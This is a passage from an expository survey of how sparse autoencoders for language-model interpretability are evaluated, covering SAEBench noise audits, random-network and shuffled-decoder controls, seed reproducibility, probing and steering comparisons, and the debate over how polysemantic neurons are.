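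Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is in SAE designs and training rather than in the assumption that features are directions. Their results show that current SAEs would fall short even if that assumption were true. But they don't show that it is true of language models, where features of another kind could cause further failures. The ranking of designs may also depend on how the data are built. Matryoshka SAEs should do well on hierarchies, so data with fewer of them might favour another design.

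### Repeating the same evaluation

Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, audited six of its scores, counting the two versions of sparse probing separately. The simplest check was to run each evaluation five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. Since the SAE never changed, any variation in the score was noise.

The table gives the results for the Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents and the average scores of a narrower SAE. "Noise" is the standard deviation divided by the average. The smallest reliable difference is about 3.9 standard deviations for someone who scores each of two SAEs once and wants 95% confidence that they differ.

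| Score | 65,000 latents | Noise | Smallest reliable difference | 16,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.2% | 0.004 | 0.763 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 | 0.756 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 | 0.820 |
| RAVEL, main score | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 | 0.696 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 | 0.287 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 | 0.138 |

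TPP is the noisiest benchmark by far. At 50 latents, the score is only 0.094, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 to be told apart. At 10 latents, the noise reached 39%, partly because the scores are so close to zero that any variation is large in percentage terms. At 500 latents, the average score rose to 0.345 and the noise fell to 2.8%.

RAVEL's main score, the average of its cause and isolation scores, is more stable than either one. It varied by only 0.2% across runs, while cause and isolation each varied by more than 2%. Presumably, the runs that changed more of the intended answers also changed more of the answers that should have stayed the same, so the differences mostly canceled out in the average.

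Of the two SAEs, the wider one scores higher on autointerp, by slightly more than the smallest reliable difference. The narrower one scores much higher on SCR, and the two score equally on sae-probes. The comparison doesn't hold L0 fixed, so it doesn't isolate the effect of width. Reducing noise with more runs would not settle which SAE is better, because the disagreement between SCR and autointerp is much larger than their noise.

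### Scores during training

Chanin next tracked the scores of four SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, as they trained on 1.5 billion tokens. Each had an L0 of 50 or 100. Scores on a good benchmark should rise as an SAE trains, and most of these did. But SCR and TPP fell in all four SAEs when the test removed 50 or more latents. SCR with 10 latents also fell in both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

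This seems to contradict Karvonen and colleagues, who reported that scores increased during training on average. The results may differ because they cover different periods of training. Karvonen and colleagues trained for up to 500 million tokens and found that many scores made most of their gains in the first 50 million, whereas Chanin's figures leave out the first 100 million. A score could easily rise at first and then decline.

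Some of the decline could be real, although Chanin plausibly treats it as a clear fault in the metrics. Training improves reconstruction but can make other things worse. The preliminary version of *SAEBench* noted that absorption increases with training time, and an SAE with more absorption should be worse at keeping a concept in a few latents.

To test how well each score distinguishes between SAE designs, Chanin took the same four SAEs and divided the spread between their average scores by the typical variation between checkpoints of the same SAE. The ratio was 14 for reconstruction error, between 5 and 7 for sae-probes, up to 4.2 for the original sparse probing, up to 3.9 for SCR, 2.6 for RAVEL and 1.8 for autointerp. By this test, SCR separates SAEs better than autointerp does. Autointerp scores are nearly the same each time they are measured, but they are also rather similar for SAEs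 that are very different.

A harder test used four versions of the Matryoshka design that differed only in how many nested groups of latents each training step used. Chanin trained each version from three random starting points and asked how much of the variation in a score came from the version, and how much from the starting point or the checkpoint. Only seven of 34 scores had more than 20% of their variation explained by the version, a level that chance would reach less than once in a thousand times:

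- mean squared error, variance explained and cosine similarity
- the share of latents that are not dead
- sae-probes with one latent and with five
- RAVEL's main score

For autointerp, the share was 16%, which Chanin counts as weak evidence of a difference. For SCR with 10 latents, the share was 9%, and each of the three starting points produced a different winner. The average rank correlation between pairs of sufficiently stable scores was 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the four SAEs in the earlier test.

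These results are weaker evidence against the benchmarks than they appear, because the four versions may be about equally good, in which case even a perfect measure would not separate them. But the results do show that if a researcher trains each version once and reports the highest score, that score may well be due to luck. Reconstruction separates SAEs most clearly, but this is not reassuring, since an SAE can reconstruct better by mixing concepts.

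### Agreement with known features

A stable score can still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data, covering five designs at seven L0 levels, and built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Some probing questions were about a single feature, such as whether feature 1,347 was present. Others combined features, because a human concept such as "the letter L" may correspond to one feature for the capital letter and another for the lowercase one. The table shows how closely each score's ranking of the SAEs matched the ground-truth ranking.

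| Score | Latents used | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 1 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |

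Sparse probing did best, with a correlation of up to 0.87. But Chanin's standard is lenient, because a score passes if it agrees with either MCC or F1. Sparse probing also stops distinguishing SAEs long before they are perfect. With 16 latents, its accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP with 10 latents had no relation to MCC, and SAEs with a higher F1 tended to score lower on it. As a control, Chanin also tested features too rare for an SAE of this width to be expected to learn. TPP agreed with MCC better on these (0.42) than on the features the SAE should have learned, which suggests that TPP scores depend on something other than quality.

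The case against SCR depends more on the settings. Removing 500 latents removes about an eighth of a 4,096-latent SAE, and most of those latents can have little to do with the misleading cue. Karvonen and colleagues had already called 500 too many for people to analyse, and based their main results on 20. With 10 latents, SCR agreed with MCC about as well as sparse probing did on single features. But even at that setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE built directly from the true features. This may be because a perfect SAE needs only one latent for the misleading feature, so the test also removes nine others that may be useful to the probe.

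Chanin's further evidence against SCR is weaker. On three variants of the synthetic data, SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 down to −0.10. But each variant had only five trained SAEs, so a small change in their order can greatly change the rank correlation. Sparse probing's correlation with MCC fell to 0 on one of the same variants, which Chanin attributes to an irregular relationship between MCC and L0 instead of a fault in the score. The evidence supports dropping TPP, as well as SCR with many latents, but it is less conclusive about SCR with few.

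This test could not include autointerp or RAVEL, because artificial features have no text to describe and no model to answer questions. The audit therefore did not check autointerp, the only neuron-level measure in SAEBench, against ground truth.

### An SAE with a shuffled decoder

Chanin tested autointerp on a deliberately broken SAE, made by shuffling the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE. Each latent still fires on the same text, but its decoder direction now comes from a different latent. Another control had random weights and the same L0 as the original SAE.

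| SAE | Sparse probing, 5 latents | Autointerp | RAVEL | SCR, 10 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 |

Autointerp and both versions of sparse probing could not detect the shuffled decoder, because they use only the encoder. Scores on RAVEL, SCR and TPP all collapsed. So although sparse probing has the best support from ground truth, an SAE with useless reconstructions could still score well on it. Reconstruction error would immediately reveal a shuffled decoder, but a subtler fault could go unnoticed, such as a latent that fires on one concept but writes a mixture of two. Autointerp might catch this if it also tested each description against the latent's effect on the output, as Bricken and colleagues did.

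RAVEL is the only audited score that is sensitive to the decoder, gives consistent results when repeated, and can distinguish similar SAEs. It is also the hardest to use with other models, because its entities and prompts in SAEBench are specific to Gemma 2 2B.

### Limits of the audit

The results on training and on telling SAEs apart come from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, and the four SAEs of different designs were each trained only once. The noise measurements also cover SAEs for GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B, with similar results. The ground-truth results depend on data that Chanin helped to design, and real activations may contain features that are not single directions, or relationships that nobody thought to include. Chanin acknowledges that even a score that passes every test might be wrong for language models. The audit leaves out absorption and unlearning.

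SAEBench's other authors do not appear to have published a reply, and researchers continue to use the scores that Chanin advises against. Before the audit, *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) evaluated a change to SAE training with five measures, including SCR and TPP. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) used both in November, about six months after the audit appeared.

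## Do good scores survive controls and comparison with simpler methods?

Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder as a control, to see whether damaging the SAE would lower its scores. Other researchers have trained SAEs on random networks, fixed part of an SAE at random values, or retrained the same SAE from different starting points. They have also compared SAEs with simpler tools for the same job.

These experiments bear on two separate claims, that latents are monosemantic and that they are useful, for instance for detecting a concept or changing what a model writes. A latent can be useful even if it is somewhat polysemantic, and being monosemantic does not guarantee that it is useful.

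### SAEs trained on random networks

If a high autointerp score showed that an SAE had found something the model learned, the score should drop for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of five versions of each model:

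- the ordinary trained model
- the model before any training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same random model, but with the original token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input)
- the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of a token's embedding each time the token occurs

For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents, and the researchers scored the descriptions by fuzzing. They expected the last version to score near chance because no word looks the same twice in it, and it did. But the three random networks often scored about as well as the trained model, especially at larger model sizes. In the smallest models the random networks scored lower, which fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose autointerp scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

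Random networks can score well because text has structure before any model processes it. Many of their latents fire on only one token, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small", which makes them easy to describe. The SAEs also had enough latents for many to fire on single tokens. Those for the largest model had about 262,000 latents, or five for every token in the vocabulary.

A random layer can preserve sparse structure in its input. If an input is a sparse sum of features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the feature directions and z has few nonzero entries, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same sparse coefficients with different directions. Nonlinear layers complicate the argument, but Heap and colleagues found that word vectors became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a small random network. Random noise passed through such a network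 also became easier to reconstruct sparsely, which suggests that these networks add some sparse structure too.

A high average score is therefore not evidence that the model learned the concepts or uses them. The score can still be informative, because a latent that fires only on "trainers" is monosemantic and should get a high autointerp score.

SAEs can find more than single words in trained models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased with depth, and some latents fired on many different tokens yet still had accurate descriptions. In the random networks the spread stayed low, but the average autointerp score did not reflect this difference. The problem may be worse for language than for other data, since an earlier study of chess found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful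 structure from trained networks than from random ones.

### SAEs with random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomized part of the SAE instead. In one control, the decoder directions stayed at random values while the encoder learned. In another, the encoder directions stayed random while the decoder and the activation thresholds learned. In a third, the decoder learned, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

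These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on the middle of Gemma 2 2B.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

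On autointerp, the trained SAE scored 0.90 and the SAE with a near-random decoder scored 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues' summary that the controls match trained SAEs is too strong, because it relies on the best control for each score. The random decoder comes close on probing but does badly on RAVEL, while the near-random decoder does well on RAVEL but worse on probing.

They also ran significance tests on two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B. The trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing with one latent and in 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Three training runs per SAE are too few to show that the two were equal in the remaining comparisons. Some of these comparisons are also uninformative because, in the later Gemma layer and in Llama, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on RAVEL, about what an intervention with no effect would get.

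The near-random decoder can still partly align with features. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction r is almost perpendicular to any given feature f, so the direction 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the constraint and still has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a decoder has practically no chance of aligning with a given feature, but they require a similarity high enough that the feature itself lies within the permitted region. A latent can carry information about a feature with much weaker alignment. In the absorption example, a latent with a similarity of only 0.12 to "starts with S" carried that information by firing strongly.

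A stricter version of the control partly answers this objection. It keeps each decoder direction at a similarity of at least 0.95 to its random start, so the direction's similarity to a feature perpendicular to that start can be at most about 0.31. The RAVEL score still fell only to 0.68, and the score for probing with one latent fell only to 0.64.

The controls also test different things. A random decoder still lets the encoder learn, and autointerp uses only the encoder. A good score with this control is therefore weak evidence about whether autointerp can recognise monosemantic latents. The random encoder is a better control for this, and autointerp scores did reflect the damage there, with only about 30% of latents scoring above 0.7.

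Probing is easier to pass by chance, because among tens of thousands of random directions, some will correlate with almost any concept. The random encoder scores 0.64, close to the 0.65 that *SAEBench* reports for the best single coordinate of the residual stream in the same part of the model. A trained SAE's score of 0.72 is easier to interpret when compared with these baselines than with the 0.50 from guessing.

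The experiment therefore undermines the use of good scores as evidence that decoder directions are correct. It doesn't show that trained SAEs learn nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues call it a critique of evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs".

Tests on artificial data give more direct evidence about directions. The data had 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present at a time, and the SAEs had the right width and L0. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but a BatchTopK SAE recovered only three features while explaining about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in language, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common features.

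These results depend heavily on experimental details. On the SynthSAEBench data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best. Korznikov and colleagues used the same data with their own training settings and a different measure of recovery, and found that Matryoshka was the worst of four designs and TopK the best.

### The same SAE from different starting points

If an SAE finds the model's own features, a second SAE trained on the same data should learn roughly the same latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights.

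Latents have no fixed order, so an algorithm paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. It did this once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

By this test, two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

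The SAEs may differ partly because the model has far more features than an SAE has latents, and each SAE learns a different sample of them. Sampling alone cannot explain the differences, because some latents reappear reliably while a large group hardly ever does. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer and found that about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new SAE, only about 1% would be missing from all eight (0.58⁸). The latents shared by all nine SAEs tended to be among those that fire most often, and the rarest latents were usually unique to one SAE, though there were exceptions.

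Overlap also depends on how the SAEs are designed and trained. It fell as SAEs became wider and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more, and earlier studies found over 90% agreement between smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2. So 30% is not a general estimate of how much of an SAE is reproducible.

These results are evidence against treating one SAE as a complete list of the model's features. If an SAE has no latent for a concept, the model may still represent that concept, and an SAE from another training run might have a latent for it. An unmatched latent can still be monosemantic. One in the Pythia experiment fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a detection score of 0.87. The latent it was paired with in another SAE fired on fragments of words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10. Latents that appeared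 in more of the SAEs had higher detection scores on average, but many that appeared in only one were also easy to describe.

Two SAEs can also capture the same structure with different latents. Suppose a model represents the day of the week as a position in a plane. One SAE might cover the plane with three decoder directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The closest pairs are 60 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no latent counts as shared, even though both SAEs cover the same plane.

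*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found evidence for this kind of explanation. In a synthetic model where features occupy several dimensions, SAEs from different seeds recovered the same subspaces but divided them into different latents. In a large study of language-model SAEs, the stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable latents had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. A low share of matching latents may therefore exaggerate how much two SAEs differ in what they capture about the model, but it is still a problem for anyone who wants to treat an individual latent as a natural unit of the model.

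### Probing for known concepts

A latent that is monosemantic and reproducible may still be no better than the alternatives at any practical task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using the 113 datasets that SAEBench later adopted for sae-probes. The tasks included identifying whether an athlete plays basketball and whether a headline came from a front page.

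They used five standard methods, including logistic regression, to train ordinary probes directly on Gemma 2 9B's activations. For SAE probes, they chose 16 or 128 latents by the same rule as SAEBench's sparse probing. They then tested whether adding SAE probes to the five ordinary methods improved results. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and tested it on new examples. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example.

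With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues also found no average gain with as few as two training examples or when one class was much rarer than the other. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, SAE probes did no better on average when many training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test examples differed in kind from the training examples. The researchers had expected SAEs to help more under these difficult conditions, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents has less opportunity to learn noise.

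A monosemantic latent can still fail as a detector. One latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", identified English texts containing the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase. The latent would score well on a neuron-level measure using English text because it responds to one thing, but that thing is narrower than the concept the probe was meant to detect.

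How often SAE probes won depended heavily on the strength of the baseline. An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each latent's highest activation across the text. Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they switched to the highest activation on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine information from several tokens, and the share fell to 8.7%.

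These results show that current SAEs add little to a probing toolkit. They are weaker evidence about whether SAEs find a model's features because, as the researchers acknowledge, even the true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they also allow that future SAEs may be more useful.

### Steering

Steering means changing a model's output by altering its activations, for example by adding a latent's decoder direction to make the model talk about that latent's concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with other steering methods in Gemma 2 2B and 9B in *AxBench*. They took the concepts from existing descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, 500 for each of four layers, and had GPT-4o mini write example texts.

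A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which a single low rating reduces more than it would an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0. This matters because strong steering can easily make a model mention a concept while ruining the rest of the answer.

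Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning the model. SAEs did worse than even a simple method, difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. SAEs also did worse than this method at detecting concepts, on a test set that included difficult cases where a related word appeared in a different sense.

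However, scores on the benchmark depend on the latents' labels. If a label is wrong, steering with that latent won't produce the labelled concept, even if the latent has a clear effect of its own. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026, *Steering LLMs?*) instead selected and labelled latents with a supervised procedure, and SAEs then came close to LoRA, a form of finetuning that takes relatively little compute, on the same benchmark. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that latents selected only for interpretability were surprisingly good at producing the labelled concept, and that high sparsity may not be necessary for this.

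Their result suggests that part of the SAEs' poor performance came from the labels and the choice of latents. But their approach loses some of the appeal of SAEs, which is that they find directions without supervision. In *AxBench*, prompting had already beaten finetuning.

### Detecting harmful requests

The most influential negative result came from the Google DeepMind interpretability team that had developed JumpReLU and Gemma Scope. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported trying to detect harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some disguised by jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's safeguards), and tested the probes on other datasets with new jailbreaks. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

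An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on the new prompts, while a single latent was much worse. About 20 latents were enough to fit the training data but did noticeably worse on the new prompts. The researchers had expected SAE probes to be more reliable under this change, because a probe that uses a few clear concepts should be less prone to error than one that uses a whole activation vector. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded some relevant information.

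Smith and colleagues gave several possible explanations, including that the SAE may have failed to learn the concept of harmful intent, or that the model may not represent it as one concept. In the second case, the latents could be monosemantic and still be the wrong tool. The team made SAE research a lower priority, citing this result and negative findings from other groups, but did not consider SAEs useless.

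Sam Marks, who had earlier used SAE latents to remove gender bias from a classifier, disputed part of the interpretation. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not give probes that generalise better, so the experiment mainly tests whether classifiers benefit from relying on a few understandable concepts. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggested the SAE had not found the right concepts. Marks's objection is a convincing argument against using the probing result to test monosemanticity, but a weaker defence of the claim that SAEs are useful, which the team had set out to test.

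Smith and colleagues at DeepMind also identify a weakness in the usual autointerp average, which counts every latent equally. An SAE for a layer with 3,584 dimensions could have 131,072 latents, of which 3,584 are uninterpretable and do all the reconstruction, while each of the others fires on one particular pair of words. More than 97% of the latents would then be easy to describe, even though the SAE explained almost nothing about the layer. Smith and colleagues recommend also reporting an average that weights each latent by how often it fires. In their own SAEs, latents that fired more often tended to be less interpretable, so the choice of average affects real comparisons.

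### Finding unknown concepts

All of these comparisons start with a concept the researchers already have in mind. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that SAEs should be more useful for finding concepts that researchers have not yet identified, such as an unsuspected cause of bias in a model's output or an unknown predictor of a patient's health. If someone can already name a concept and label examples of it, a probe can learn it directly.

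The critics' own experiments provide examples. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks separated harmless from harmful prompts very well. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have succeeded without detecting harm. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing, where the AI texts more often ended with a period.

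They also found a latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known dataset labels as grammatical. A panel of three language models classified 25% of the dataset's labels as wrong. On the mislabelled examples, this one latent was more accurate than either logistic regression or a probe using 128 latents.

Yet simpler methods could also find these problems. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran an ordinary probe for AI writing over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation, which pointed to the same flaw. Logistic regression also flagged the mislabelled sentences. Marks mentions an exercise in which investigators looked for a hidden problem in a model, and semantic search of the training data was a good alternative to SAEs.

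SAEs still have one advantage over probes, which is that they offer many separate candidates, often with descriptions, while a probe gives a single direction that may combine several causes. It is therefore plausible that SAEs are useful for discovery, but this claim still needs to be tested against strong alternatives, as the claim about probing was.

An SAE can also be useful for discovery without giving a full account of the model. Some latents can be polysemantic and some features can lack a latent, as long as some latents suggest a good hypothesis that researchers can check in another way. Training several SAEs from different seeds might even help, since each could have latents for concepts that the others miss.

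The random-network results limit what such a discovery can establish, because a latent may reveal a pattern in the text that the model did not learn and does not use. Such a latent can still help researchers find errors in a dataset, but a claim about how the model works needs further evidence, such as a change in the model's behaviour when researchers alter the latent.

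## How polysemantic are the neurons in the first place?

Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed too polysemantic to study directly. Two findings did much to create that impression. A neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars, and in 2023 OpenAI found good descriptions for very few of a language model's neurons. Nick Cammarata worked on both. In October 2026 Cammarata, now at the AI company Goodfire, published an essay arguing that most neurons are easy to understand and that researchers, himself included, had misread the evidence. If he is right, SAEs solve a smaller problem than researchers thought.

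### Cats, cars and V shapes

In 2020 Chris Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron called 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. The neuron fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars. The researchers saw nothing that the two had in common, so it became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. They also found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They took this as a sign of superposition, with the network storing the car feature across them so that later neurons could retrieve it.

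OpenAI applied the explain-and-simulate method to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Only 1.7% of them, about 5,200, were interpretable by the study's most generous measure. Older studies also found neurons hard to interpret. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites work from 2013 in which the neurons of image models were no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons, and work from 2020 that found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron in a language model.

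In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now describes the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. A cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle both have one. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner also activate the neuron, and that round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata revised the essay on October 30 to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

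"V shapes" is a better description of the neuron than "cats or cars" because it predicts more, such as the neuron firing for a pool table. But a few well-chosen examples do not show how often the neuron fails to fire for V shapes on other objects, so it may respond to a narrower group of things than the description implies.

Cammarata writes that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, so the network was not representing a car there. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of the same kind.

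Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that researchers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network that runs short of neurons should start to combine unrelated concepts in single neurons. He reports that the smaller networks instead had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

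This does not contradict the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, which did store unrelated features in overlapping directions. Their basic experiments used independent artificial features, so the networks had no similar features to merge. Natural images do contain similar features that a network can merge. The InceptionV1 result is good evidence that polysemanticity in one image model had causes other than superposition, but it does not rule out superposition in language models, which have far more to store.

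### Poles and offshoots

Cammarata counts neuron "poles", the strongly positive and strongly negative ends of a neuron's range. In preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

Counting poles is reasonable, for the same reason that it is fair to split neurons by sign before comparing them with latents, but it makes neurons look less polysemantic than counting whole neurons would. A neuron that is positive on French and negative on computer code has two clean poles. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons are clean at both poles, and many of those have a different job at each pole.

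The answer also depends on what counts as "one main job". Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron adds things during training that resemble what it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Each step is easy to follow, but "iy" and "do it yourself" have nothing obvious in common. Superposition, by contrast, would put unrelated things together because they rarely occur at the same time.

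Some neurons look polysemantic only because the observer has missed what their inputs have in common. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an essay describing a neuron in a frontier language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words in them, and translating the Bengali led to the same explanation.

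Independent evidence suggests that these groupings are not arbitrary. *Signal in the Noise*, by Gong, Lai and colleagues, found that polysemantic structures transfer between language models with different architectures and training. If each network had packed its concepts together at random, the combinations should differ from one model to the next. The paper still attributes these structures to superposition and describes the associations behind them as not fully intelligible, so a grouping can be systematic without matching a single concept that people would recognise.

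### Objections to the count

The jump from 1.7% to 90% attracted the most attention, but Mowshowitz points out that it is not a like-for-like comparison. Both the models and the tests differ. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Cammarata has also re-examined GPT-2 XL, which removes the difference in models.

| Model | Units examined | What counted as a success | Share |
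|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | all 307,200 neurons | a description that predicts activations well | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | random sample of 500 neurons | one main meaning | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | neuron poles | one main job | about 90% |

With a random sample of 500, the sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way, so chance cannot explain the difference between 1.7% and 70%. The change of test might explain much of it. The essay mentions a Titanic neuron that seemed to respond to unrelated things. In many of those cases it was detecting that "boat" was about to come next, which Cammarata's tool missed because it used only earlier text. Such a neuron could fail the 2023 test because of a bad description and pass the new one. But a polysemantic neuron that fires strongly on "dog" and weakly on "tax" could also pass the new test, because it responds mainly to "dog".

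According to *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, in IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

Cammarata concedes much of this in a long footnote. The share of neurons that respond to only one thing depends on how far down the activation range one looks and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Cammarata included a number mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one, and he asks readers to treat it as a rough guide. In the samples he has examined more closely, counting only strong activations, he puts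 the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures nearer 97%, though he notes that the samples are small. He thinks the exact boundaries between concepts matter less than why things share a neuron.

That is a fair reply to someone deciding whether neurons are worth studying, but it helps less with scoring them, because a score needs a rule for what counts as one concept. An investigator who expects every neuron to have one function, and has AI tools to search for it, can probably find a connection between many unrelated things. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators judged random directions in BERT to be as meaningful as neurons, so any audit of neurons needs to apply the same test to random directions for comparison.

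Other objections concern what clean neurons would achieve. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because knowing what makes a neuron fire is only a small part of knowing what the network computes with it.

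Nanda also points out that neurons might together represent something that none of them represents alone. In a deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but help to represent a dangerous plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The cat-and-car neuron shows how this could work. If it detects V shapes, the network needs other neurons, perhaps for fur and wheels, to tell a cat from a car. Every neuron could then be monosemantic while "cat" still had no neuron of its own, and anyone looking for "cat" would have to find the right combination of neurons. SAEs are designed to find such combinations, or directions.

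### The companion paper

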